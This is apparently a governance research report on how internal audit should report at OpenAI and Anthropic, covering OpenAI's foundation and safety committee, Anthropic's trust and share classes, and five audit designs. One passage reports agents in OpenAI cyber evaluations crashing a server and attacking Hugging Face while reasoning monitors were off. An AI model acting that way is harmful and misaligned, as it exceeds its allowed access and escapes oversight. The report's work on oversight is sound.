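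*OpenAI Report Card* goes further and treats proper staffing of the SSC as a requirement of the memorandum. The memorandum obliges the company to supply what the foundation reasonably needs but does not mention staff for the SSC, so the foundation has to ask for them. Without staff, even a committee of experts would have trouble following up audit findings, for example by checking after three months whether the product team has started recording its sign-offs.

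The Hugging Face incident is the review's main evidence that oversight may be too thin. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. The review could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures, though OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

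An internal auditor might have caught the gap in monitoring earlier by comparing OpenAI's public statements about the importance of monitoring with a list of the evaluations its monitors covered. The auditor would not have needed to judge how dangerous the models were. Under paragraph 10, Kolter would have been entitled to the finding once it went to the company's board, but not if the auditor had reported it only to the head of research.

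The review also makes it harder for the auditor to choose criteria. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dated from April 2025 and did not reflect the split between foundation and company. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would update the framework. In May 2026 the company had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. According to the review, this document is narrower: it largely covers models that OpenAI deploys externally, and it leaves out the Preparedness Framework's rule that the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, determines whether safeguards are sufficient.

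If a team released a model without asking the Safety Advisory Group, it might therefore breach OpenAI's policy without breaching the framework that SB 53 makes enforceable. An auditor should test the release against both documents and say which one the team breached, because management could otherwise truthfully answer that the release complied with "the framework".

OpenAI does not appear to have replied to the review publicly. The closest thing to a reply is its announcement of Christiano's appointment, which came at most a few days later. OpenAI said the appointment built on the commitments made to the two attorneys general and brought in someone prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. The announcement addresses the missing director but not the questions about the SSC's staff and the company's committees.

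### What OpenAI says about its internal auditors

Three job postings from 2026 describe an audit team that OpenAI is building "from the ground up". They are the best public evidence about the team, but they don't describe its charter or identify its head. In all three, OpenAI promises to preserve the team's independence and presents it as both an independent assurance provider and a trusted adviser to management.

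OpenAI's posting for a *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader* comes closest to including safety. The person in this job audits security, infrastructure, software development and emerging AI risks, including model governance, responsible AI, monitoring and human oversight. They examine system logs, code repositories and access controls. A missing release sign-off would easily count as a model governance issue, and a gap in the monitoring of evaluations as a monitoring issue. But the posting does not mention dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework or the SSC, so it can only be inferred that OpenAI means the team to audit its release decisions.

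The other two jobs are more conventional. The *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader* covers finance, operations and compliance with regulation, which could include SB 53. The *Finance & Operations Audit Leader* covers accounting and financial controls, with forensic reviews of suspected fraud or of people bypassing controls. In both, AI appears mainly as a tool for finance and operations staff. On this evidence, one of the three advertised senior posts deals with the technology that OpenAI sells, and that auditor would also have to cover cybersecurity.

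The cybersecurity post calls for at least 12 to 15 years of experience in fields such as security engineering or technology audit. It also calls for knowledge of AI and machine learning risks, though a demonstrated ability to learn quickly can substitute for experience with AI-assisted techniques. Someone with this background could establish that a team skipped an evaluation or ran it on the wrong version of a model, but might need a researcher's help to judge the quality of the evaluation.

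Each posting calls for clear reporting to executive management, regulators and "the Board". Unlike at most companies, that term is ambiguous at OpenAI, where it could mean the company's board, the foundation's board or, because they share nine members, both. The company's board is more likely, because the auditors would work for the company and its Audit and Risk Committee is the obvious recipient of their reports. But a chief audit executive with an urgent finding about a shared director shouldn't have to guess which board is meant.

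OpenAI's careers page lists all three jobs under Finance. This may only be a way of sorting vacancies. If it means that the head of internal audit reports administratively to the chief financial officer, OpenAI would face the conflict over treasury audits that the Institute of Internal Auditors warns about, since two of the jobs include them. A safety audit would raise a milder conflict. The chief financial officer doesn't decide whether a model is safe, but is responsible for the revenue forecast, which a delayed release affects.

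OpenAI has published more about its outside assessors than about its internal audit. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) sets out protocols for scoping the assessors' work, resolving disputes and publishing results. OpenAI could publish a similar page on internal audit and explain in one paragraph whom it reports to.

### The planned listing

A stock market listing would make some of this public. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC but had not decided when to list, and said "it may be a while" (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In July, Quartz (2026) described preparations for a potential autumn listing, while Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, pointed to 2027. OpenAI does not appear to have taken a further formal step since. A public prospectus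 would normally name the audit committee's members and describe its duties, which would answer Not For Private Gain's question about whether the committee exists.

The Audit and Risk Committee would have to satisfy the federal independence rules as well as the memorandum. Vélez's and Vince's companies are OpenAI customers. This would not by itself exclude either of them under the federal ban on taking fees from OpenAI, since customers pay it. The board would have to assess those ties using the stock exchange's independence tests and its own judgement.

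Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive a listing. The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, which offers some reassurance. The foundation can appoint directors and veto changes to the governance guidelines only while it holds the Class N shares. Kolter's right to attend the company's meetings and receive its safety papers has no such condition. As written, the foundation could therefore give up control of the company's board and still have him present when the auditors report.

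## Anthropic: a listed company, a trust and a founders' share

Anthropic is already a listed company, while OpenAI is still preparing to become one. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the offering closed the next day (Anthropic, 2026). A trust elects most of the seven directors on its single board, and the founders control the vote for the rest through a voting company. Neither the trust nor the voting company oversees internal audit by default, but the trust elects most of the directors who could.

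### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes five classes of common stock. Three of them give their holders only a vote, with no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
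| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public and other stockholders | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

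According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, the trust elects four directors and the general vote elects three. The founders therefore cannot choose most of the board, and the trust has no say on general stockholder matters. Zinner adds that one seat requires additional approval. If this is one of the trust's four seats, as it seems to be, the trust can fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

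The founders vote their Class F share as a group. If no majority of them agrees, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share disappears once the founders' voting company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so together they have somewhat more than 50.1% of the general vote.

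Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. An investor can propose a stronger internal audit function, but the proposal will fail if the founders oppose it.

The listing did make it easier for outside stockholders to sue over the directors' balancing duty. They now need only $2 million of stock, rather than 2% of the company. At the closing price of $88.91 that Zinner gives for 20 November, that is about 22,500 shares.

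### What changed with the listing

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a LessWrong user, describes the certificate of incorporation in force in early October. Common stockholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Preferred investors elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. The trust had four seats. Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan held two, Chris Liddell, by process of elimination, held another, and one was vacant.

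The trust has had the right to elect four directors, a majority, since February 2026, according to Zinner, and the listing did not change that. The listing mainly changed the other three seats. Investors no longer have a seat of their own, and the founders now have most of the votes for all three. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company then asked its stockholders to approve the arrangement.

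The October certificate also let the chief executive break ties on the board, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. With one of the trust's seats empty, the board had six members, so the two Amodeis and Razavi could have tied a vote, leaving the chief executive to decide it. If an auditor had wanted the board to order a review of the research division's release decisions and the directors had split three to three, the chief executive could have blocked the review unless it concerned him personally. It is unclear whether the tie-break survived the listing, and anyone who relies on the trust's majority should check.

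### What the trust can do

The LTBT has five seats. Four trustees served at the time of the October filing: Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and a majority of existing trustees chooses new ones. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic (2026) stated that trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its managers and investors.

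None of these four trustees is among the directors whom loops lists. This separation is an advantage over OpenAI, where most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If Anthropic's directors knew about a missing safety sign-off and did nothing, an auditor who went to the trustees would be speaking to people who had no part in that decision.

The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. If the board dismissed the chief audit executive over an unwelcome report, the trustees could replace up to four directors. The new majority could then rehire the audit executive, though probably too late to save the investigation.

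The trust must also receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The document's examples are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. An ordinary product release does not seem to count, even if it skipped its safety review, so the trustees would probably not learn of a missing sign-off through these notices.

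The trustees are more likely to hear about it by using their right to request information. An audit report on release sign-offs fits the trust's purpose well and would contain little of the confidential customer information that the company may withhold. The bigger difficulty is that trustees cannot request a report unless they know it exists. Sending them a list of the year's planned audits each January would solve this.

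The trust also has a role in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Under the policy, Anthropic writes risk reports on its models. The trust can request an external review of a report, approves the reviewers and receives regular safety briefings.

This is the closest the trustees come to ordering an audit, but an external reviewer and an internal auditor would look for different things. The reviewer might judge whether Anthropic has underestimated the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon. The internal auditor would check whether the evaluations described in the risk report took place, on the right version of the model and before its release. A reviewer who works only from that report could miss a skipped evaluation that an auditor with access to the logs would find.

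If internal audit told the trustees that a team had skipped a sign-off, the trustees could request an external review of the next risk report and ask the reviewer to look at the same team. Internal audit could also check what managers tell the trustees in the safety briefings. The trustees' only other obvious way to check those briefings is to ask for the underlying documents.

### What the trust cannot do

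According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic states in its S-1 that the trust and its trustees have no authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy. The trustees influence the company mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" and did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy.

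Unless some other document gives them more power, the trustees therefore cannot approve internal audit's plan, raise its budget or tell an auditor to open a particular file. They do not meet most of the audit standards' criteria for being the board. They could ask the directors they elected to do these things, but the directors could refuse.

The trust agreement and a voting agreement mentioned in the certificate of incorporation could change this analysis. The trust agreement was not public in early October. According to loops, the voting agreement was not public either, and it may bind the trust to elect directors in certain ways. Loops thought the listing might make both documents public, so a chief audit executive should look for them among the exhibits to the registration statement, or ask the company's lawyers for copies, before deciding what the trustees may see.

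The trustees' expertise also limits the trust. None of the four trustees whom Lichtenberg lists is known mainly for work on AI, though in 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

That is a serious criticism of a trust whose purpose concerns advanced AI, but it matters less for internal audit than for most of the trust's work. Whether staff followed the release policy is a question of governance. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve, which examines the internal audit functions of the large banks it supervises, and Stubbs can presumably follow a technical argument about how an evaluation was run. The trustees would be less able to judge an audit that depended on whether the evaluation was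 any good.

### Who can override the trust

Under Anthropic's original design, most changes to the trust would need agreement from the trustees and from either the board or the other stockholders. But the design also included what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions, which would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors. Anthropic did not give the percentages in its 2023 account.

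*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the trust had its majority, argues from these provisions that the trust's control could be nominal, because stockholders could take its power away if they strongly disliked something the trustees did.

In October 2026, loops found no provision in the certificate of incorporation for overriding the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shares. The failsafe is therefore presumably in the trust agreement. A law paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June found that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

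The listing seems to have changed who can use the override. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which suggests that the "limited matters" on which Class E stock votes include changes to the trust's powers. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside holders, own Class N stock, which has no general vote. Before the listing, the worry was that investors would remove a trust that cost them money, but what the company's own leaders and staff would do is now at least as important.

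This is awkward for internal audit, because it checks the founders and the staff. Suppose an audit finds that a founder approved a release without the required safety review, and the trustees respond by replacing two directors. If Mowshowitz is right, the founder could then ask colleagues to vote to curb the trust. Knowing this, the trustees might hesitate to act on the audit report.

### The case for the trust

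Anthropic and its lawyers defend the override as a safeguard for an untested structure. Anthropic argued in 2023 that such structures are rarely right at the first attempt, and Morley and colleagues describe the supermajority vote as a failsafe that protects stockholders from the trustees' actions. Trustees who choose their own successors and answer to no electorate could also go wrong, for instance by using their seats to pursue a cause that has little to do with AI. A company would have found it hard to raise money if nobody could override such trustees.

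The founders would also have to win over their employees, who have no vote on ordinary matters and no obvious reason to side with a founder in a dispute about a skipped safety check. Many joined because of the company's stated mission, but they also tend to own stock, and a dispute that threatened its value would test their loyalties.

The trust's position may also strengthen over time. Its share has no expiry date, while the founders' share ends when enough of them leave, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. The law paper in Fortune's report preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's despite the termination clause, but it did not claim that Anthropic had resolved the tension between mission and money.

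The critics are right that the trust could lose a fight with a united company, but an auditor rarely needs the trustees to win one. Most findings call for a director to ask an awkward question, and directors appointed by the trust have some reason to ask it if they think the trustees will read the same report. The trust's weakness is therefore a stronger reason to give the auditor other protections as well than to keep audit reports from the trustees.

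The trustees' use of their powers so far is more troubling. The director Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trust had not filled his seat, according to loops. Electing directors is the one power that nobody disputes the trust has, yet the empty seat left it without a majority for about five months on a board where the chief executive could break ties. The delay raises the concern that the trustees may also be slow to answer an auditor. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's governance.

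### The audit committee

The cover page of the registration statement does not mention an audit committee or internal audit. For more on Anthropic's governance, it refers readers to the "Management" section, where a prospectus normally names each committee's members and describes its duties. Even without that section, a reader can infer a good deal from the listing rules and the list of directors.

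A trustee cannot join the committee without also joining the board. The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November 2026, so the committee needs an independent majority by 16 February 2027 and must be fully independent by 18 November 2027.

Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the three seats that the general vote fills, and neither can count as independent because both are executives. The trust fills four of the other five seats. Once the committee has three independent members, as Nasdaq will require, the trust must therefore have elected at least two of them. If the committee oversees internal audit, the trustees will have chosen most of the people overseeing it, even though they may have no authority over it themselves.

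The pool of candidates is small. Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, would be an obvious choice to read financial statements. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, where regulators expect written proof that someone approved each safety step. Razavi, if she is still on the board, would have to show that neither she nor the investors she came to represent have disqualifying ties to the company. If the trust leaves its fourth seat empty, the committee could include every independent director, and an auditor with a complaint about the committee would then have no independent director outside it to tell.

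Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so the directors who handle nominations need not be independent. Zinner reports that the trustees must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before they appoint new trustees. Managers could in principle sit on that committee and learn early who is about to join the trust, though the notice does not give them a veto.

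Any power the committee has over internal audit has to come from its charter, so that is the first place to check whom Anthropic's internal auditors answer to. The relevant wording is some version of "appoint and remove the head of internal audit". If the charter only has the committee "review" internal audit's work, management keeps the power to dismiss the head.

### Internal audit and the financial controls

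It is unclear who heads internal audit at Anthropic, how many internal auditors the company has and whether they look at safety. Nasdaq's rules do not require it to have internal auditors, but it must assess its financial controls under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. If its financial year follows the calendar, the first assessment is due in early 2028.

That is a large job at any company, and Anthropic's finances are unusual. Zinner puts its contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion of the total due in the twelve months after September 2026. Some suppliers are also stockholders. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers financing to help Anthropic pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of stock in the private sale alongside the offering. An auditor could easily spend a year on these contracts without looking at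 a safety review.

Companies that have just listed often give the whole section 404 programme to internal audit, because auditors know how controls work and nobody else has the time. The programme involves identifying what could go wrong in the accounts, writing down the controls that should prevent it, testing those controls and getting managers to fix the ones that fail. Auditors can do the testing without much difficulty, but having them run the programme causes problems.

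For example, an auditor might design a rule that two people must approve every payment to a computing supplier, then train the finance team to use it. If the rule later fails because one person can approve twice under different accounts, the auditor has to report their own mistake to the audit committee. They may do so honestly, but the committee hired internal audit so that it would not have to rely on people assessing their own work.

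The Institute of Internal Auditors presumes in its Standards that auditors are not objective about an activity they were responsible for within the previous twelve months. If the chief audit executive has a continuing job outside internal audit, the charter must describe the job and its safeguards, and someone outside internal audit must oversee any assurance work on that area. Any loss of objectivity also affects the outside auditor, who can rely on the internal auditors' tests only as far as those auditors are competent and objective.

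The cleanest solution is to give the programme to someone in finance, such as the chief accounting officer, and have internal audit test it. If Anthropic cannot staff that in its first year, internal audit could set up the programme. Anthropic would name a date for handing it over and hire an outside firm to check it for the audit committee until twelve months after the handover.

The same problem arises in safety work. A research team building a release checklist may well ask an auditor for help, since the auditor knows what makes a checklist easy to evade. This advice is useful, and the Standards allow it. But if the auditor decides which evaluations the checklist requires, or signs it before each launch, internal audit has become part of the release process and someone else needs to audit that process.

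A job advertisement would give some idea of what Anthropic intends internal audit to cover. If it lists only experience with section 404 and revenue systems, the team is a finance team. If the scope includes safety, the advertisement should mention the Responsible Scaling Policy, model evaluations or access to model weights, and ask for someone who can read the related records.

### Where an audit report would go

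The answers below apply to an audit report on the missing sign-off. Most are inferences from company law and the powers described above, because the trust's rights do not refer to internal audit.

| Body | Receives the report by right | Could request an audit | Could act on the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit committee | If its charter or internal audit's charter provides for it | Yes, with authority from the board | Yes, by making management respond |
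| Full board | Yes, as the body that runs the company | Yes | Yes, from changing a procedure to dismissing the chief executive |
| LTBT | No automatic right, but may request information that suits its purpose | Could ask the board; can request an external review of a risk report | By replacing directors |
| Founders' voting company | No, though founders who are executives may see it at work | No, except through the board | By replacing the directors whom the general vote elects |
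| Employees with Class E stock | No | No | Only by voting on limited matters |
| Public stockholders | No | No | By suing, if together they own enough stock |

This table lists the founders only as stockholders, but they also manage the company. As managers, they would usually see a draft audit report before any director did, since auditors normally ask the people they have audited to check the facts and propose a remedy. Daniela Amodei also chairs the board. She is a fellow executive and the chief executive's sister, so an auditor with a finding about him would be unwise to take it to her. Internal audit's charter should specify that such findings go first to the head of the audit committee.

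The trustees, by contrast, have the least to lose from a delayed release of anyone in the table, and they would probably be the last to hear that a sign-off was missing. The directors they elected might read the report the day it arrived, but directors owe the company confidentiality and may not be free to pass it on, so an auditor should not assume that the trustees know what those directors know.

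## Choosing among the possible reporting designs

A developer with a second governing body above its board, such as a nonprofit or trust, can arrange internal audit in at least five ways. It can leave the second body out of internal audit, or put that body in charge of it. It can divide oversight of internal audit between an audit committee and a safety committee. It can keep internal audit under the audit committee but let the second body see reports and hear appeals. Or the second body can hire a few auditors of its own.

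OpenAI and Anthropic have not announced which of these designs they use, so the recommendations for them below are judgements about what would suit each company, not descriptions of what it does now.

### The proposals of Schuett and of Gomez and colleagues

Schuett first argued for internal audit at AI developers in 2023, with a blueprint for setting it up. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett 2023), revised for the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2024, leaves out the blueprint and focuses on the argument.

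The revised paper describes three benefits of internal audit. It can find weak risk management, for instance by challenging researchers who evaluate their own models and have a reason to play down worrying results. It gives directors a source of information besides the executives. It gives staff somewhere to report concerns. In Schuett's example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up.

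Schuett also describes three drawbacks of internal audit: it slows people down, senior managers find informal ways to influence it, and it depends on auditors who also understand AI, and there seem to be few of them.

In the 2023 blueprint, the chief audit executive reports to the board of directors, ideally its audit committee, and informs senior management. The internal audit team may examine all of the developer's risk management. If a manager refuses access, the team tells the board, which can raise the refusal with management. The chief audit executive needs permission to share reports with outsiders, presumably including a nonprofit parent or a trust.

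Schuett's argument is conceptual and draws on professional standards and research in other industries. Schuett also cites a survey in which 86% of 51 experts agreed that developers of artificial general intelligence should have an internal audit team. This is decent evidence that the idea is popular in the field, but it doesn't help to choose a reporting line.

Gomez and colleagues largely assume that internal audit is justified and ask how to run it. They review auditing standards and AI governance research, covering what to audit, who should do it, how often, and what the auditors may see. They favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists as needed. The board approves the audit plan or delegates approval to a committee, typically a risk committee.

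They treat yearly audits as the baseline for high-risk areas and add unscheduled reviews, which take six to eight weeks, for surprises such as a release without the required safety sign-off. They also cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major model releases. An eight-week review fits into that interval, but a developer that releases a model every month would ship the next one before the review ended. Whoever can stop a release therefore needs to hear about a missing sign-off when the review starts.

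Neither proposal deals with layered control. Schuett mentions OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust in one sentence, as innovative structures at companies that seemed to lack ordinary safeguards such as a chief risk officer. Gomez and colleagues write about "the board" as if there were only one. Their advice on skills, costs and access still helps compare the five designs.

### The company's audit committee alone

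Having internal audit report to the audit committee of the company's board is the simplest and cheapest design. The board can give the committee all the powers that internal audit relies on, and the auditor takes instructions from one body. If the foundation or trust that controls the company lost its shares, the auditor would still report to the same committee.

Its weakness is that the appointing body learns only what the directors choose to pass on, and the directors may want the release as much as the executives do. A stock market listing adds to the pressure to release. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, points out that Anthropic now has to report every quarter to investors who expect a return.

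Directors have commercial reasons to listen to auditors. Schuett notes that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. According to Vonk, Anthropic's founders reserved the option, in their letter to investors, of moving more slowly for the sake of safety even at a competitive disadvantage, and directors who delay a release can point to that letter. Unlike Bard's mistakes, though, a dangerous release may mostly hurt people outside the company, and the share price is a poor guide to that kind of harm.

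The appointing body picked these directors and can replace them, but it cannot judge them well if it never learns how they respond to audit reports. This design is adequate for most findings, and weakest when the directors knew about the missing sign-off and did nothing.

### The appointing body alone

If directors and executives are both under pressure to release, one appealing option is to have internal audit answer to people who are not. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity in the company, so they would have no financial reason to want an auditor to withhold findings, and managers could not win them over with a good sales forecast. Auditors could also report findings about the directors to someone other than the directors.

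In practice, internal audit could not answer to the appointing body alone. That body doesn't run the company, so it would first have to negotiate for power over the company's records, the audit budget and the auditor's dismissal, which could take a long time. The directors would still need the reports to meet their own duty of oversight, and if the company were listed on the New York Stock Exchange, its audit committee would also have to help oversee internal audit.

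The auditor's protection would also depend on the appointing body staying in power. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. That board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the business. An auditor who relied on it for protection would have lost most of those protectors within a week, during a dispute over whether the chief executive had been candid with the board.

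A rule that moves internal audit to the company's audit committee if the appointing body loses its powers would help, but the committee would then inherit an auditor it had not chosen and who might already be investigating its members.

### A split between an audit committee and a safety committee

Few directors can judge both how a company books its revenue and how well it tests for dangerous capabilities. So under this design, the audit committee oversees audits of finance and compliance, and a safety committee oversees audits of evaluations, security and releases.

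The split is easiest to defend if both committees belong to the company's own board, because they then draw on the same legal authority and the full board can settle disputes between them. If the safety committee belongs to the parent, as at OpenAI, the auditor answers to two boards. Suppose the parent's committee wants the audit team to spend March on release sign-offs, while the company's committee wants it to work on revenue controls before a listing. Neither committee can overrule the other, and the parent's main remedy is to replace directors, which is too drastic for a scheduling dispute.

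Even within one board, many findings don't fit into a single category. A missing safety sign-off, for example, is a safety matter, but it may also breach SB 53, which would make it a compliance matter. If a senior executive ordered the team to skip the sign-off, the audit committee should also ask whether that executive has bypassed financial controls. Somebody has to decide how to classify the finding, and an executive who prefers that a particular committee hear it may try to influence that decision.

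Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax as a warning. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax had documented risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Seeing only the governance papers would have reassured a committee, and seeing only the list of unpatched servers might have led it to miss that the company's risk management had failed too.

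When it is unclear which committee should receive a report, sending it to both solves much of this problem. Control over the auditor's budget, plan and dismissal is harder to share, because each committee can assume that the other is protecting the auditor. One committee should hold these powers, while the safety committee has a say in the plan and receives the reports it needs. Novo Nordisk's other committees have a similar role.

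### The audit committee, with rights for the appointing body

Under this design, internal audit still reports functionally to the company's audit committee. The appointing body, or its safety committee, has a right to information, and the auditor has a right to escalate matters to it.

This design leaves the legal powers where they are, and only one body instructs the auditor. Because the company's board approves the arrangement in advance, the auditor doesn't have to ask for permission during a crisis. The design takes few extra resources, mostly some of the chief audit executive's time. If the appointing body loses its powers, internal audit can no longer report or appeal to it, but keeps its budget and reporting line.

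A determined audit committee could still get around an information right. The right covers only reports that exist, so a committee that wants to hide the release process can leave it off the audit plan. The appointing body would then receive reports on travel expenses, for example, but not on release sign-offs. To reduce this risk, it should also see the audit plan and any audits that the chief audit executive proposed but the committee rejected. It could then ask the committee to explain its choices, though the explanation might be inadequate.

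Each additional reader also raises the chance of a leak, and an audit report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. Gomez and colleagues treat interviews and incident records as fairly sensitive because they show how staff bypass controls under pressure. They suggest tiered access, where some people see more than others, and supervised rooms for the most sensitive material. The trustees of an appointing body rarely need the details. Auditors can tell them who decided to release a model without its sign-off and leave out how someone could misuse it.

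Sending trustees too much is also a risk. Schuett warns that boards can suffer "assurance fatigue" when several groups of checkers report to them without coordinating. Part-time trustees who receive forty reports a year may read none of them carefully.

### A second audit staff for the appointing body

An appointing body with its own auditors does not have to trust the company's. Its auditors could check whether managers had fixed the sign-off process, and the company could not cut the auditors' pay or reassign them. They would also help a committee of busy part-time directors understand the information it receives.

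This is the most expensive design. Schuett suggests that a developer start with a chief audit executive and two full-time auditors and grow to three to five auditors over two years. A second staff of the same size would double the starting cost. Both teams would also recruit from the small group of people who know both auditing and AI.

It would also complete few audits a year. The sample audit plan of Gomez and colleagues allots 100 days to an audit of cyber-capability evaluations, 100 to safety classifiers and 80 to incident response. If these are person-days, the three audits would take up nearly two thirds of the year for two auditors working about 220 days each. Schuett imagines quicker audits, with at least two people working for two to four weeks. Both sets of figures are illustrative, and nobody will know which is more realistic until a developer publishes its experience.

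Access is a bigger obstacle than cost, since the second staff would need the company's agreement to see its records. Outsiders have worked under such agreements. Gomez and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave Apollo Research limited, fixed-term access to the private reasoning of two models. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk mainly by examining the company's answers about the assumptions behind it. Such a review can be useful, but auditors who work from a company's answers depend on it to answer truthfully, and the appointing body wanted to avoid that dependence.

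The two audit teams could also disagree. If the company's auditors concluded that the policy did not require sign-off for a minor update and the foundation's auditors concluded that it did, managers would quote whichever report suited them.

These problems are smaller if the second staff is one or two people who read the company's audit reports, retest a few findings and follow up on repairs. They would check internal audit without replacing it, because the company's auditors would still do most of the fieldwork. They would still lose their employer, and probably their access, if the appointing body lost its powers.

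### How the designs score

The marks below are based on the five questions about access, budget, dismissal, understanding and action. They are for a company whose appointing body can choose directors but has no other power over it, apart from any rights the design itself creates. For the last design, the marks cover only the second staff.

| Design | Access to records | Budget | Protection from dismissal | Understanding | Action on findings |
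|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit committee alone | Good: it can open any file | Good: it sets the budget | Good: it can refuse a dismissal | Partial: often better on finance than on models | Partial: it can order any repair, but nobody else steps in if directors are at fault |
| Appointing body alone | Poor: it has no right to the files | Poor: the company holds the money | Partial: it can replace directors, but only afterwards | Partial: it knows the mission but sees little of the business | Partial: replacing directors is too drastic for most findings |
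| Split by subject | Good within one board; partial if the parent has the safety committee | Partial: two committees compete for one budget | Partial: each may leave it to the other | Good: each committee reads what it knows | Partial: some findings fall between the committees |
| Audit committee, with rights for the appointing body | Good: same as for the audit committee alone | Good: same as for the audit committee alone | Good: the committee can refuse, and outsiders hear of the attempt | Partial: more readers help only if they have the skills | Good: the committee orders repairs, and the appointing body can act if it doesn't |
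| Second audit staff | Partial: it needs the company's agreement | Partial: the appointing body decides, if it has money | Good: the company is not its employer | Good: full-time specialists can explain the findings | Partial: it can advise, but the appointing body still has only drastic powers |

Adding up the marks would be misleading, because access, budget and protection from dismissal matter most. Only two designs have good marks on all three, and both make the company's audit committee responsible for internal audit. The one that also gives rights to the appointing body does better when the directors are at fault, and it costs only a little more.

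This ranking depends on how often the audit committee would be the problem. Someone who expects directors to side with a launch nearly every time should prefer a second staff, despite the cost, because the other designs let those directors choose what to audit. The audit committee alone could be a reasonable choice for someone who expects this to be rare. There is too little evidence from AI developers to show how often it would happen. An information right is a sensible choice under that uncertainty, since it adds little burden if the committee is honest and gives some warning if it isn't.

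The rights should also match what the second body can do. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, so a report on a missing sign-off may lose most of its value within days. Anthropic's trust can replace directors or request an outside review of a risk report, both of which take weeks or months. The trust needs reliable information about how the directors treat audit findings, but it can wait a little longer to receive it.

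Anthropic's trustees are also more separate from the company's board than the OpenAI foundation's directors are from OpenAI's board. OpenAI therefore needs a design that sends audit reports to people who did not take part in the decision. Anthropic's trustees already meet that condition, so the main need there is to give them enough information.

### A design for OpenAI

Internal audit at OpenAI should report functionally to the company's Audit and Risk Committee. It should send every serious safety finding to that committee and the full Safety and Security Committee (SSC) at the same time, and show the SSC the audit plan each year. This would mostly let the rest of the SSC see what its chair, Zico Kolter, can already see, and it would also cover reports that go only to the Audit and Risk Committee.

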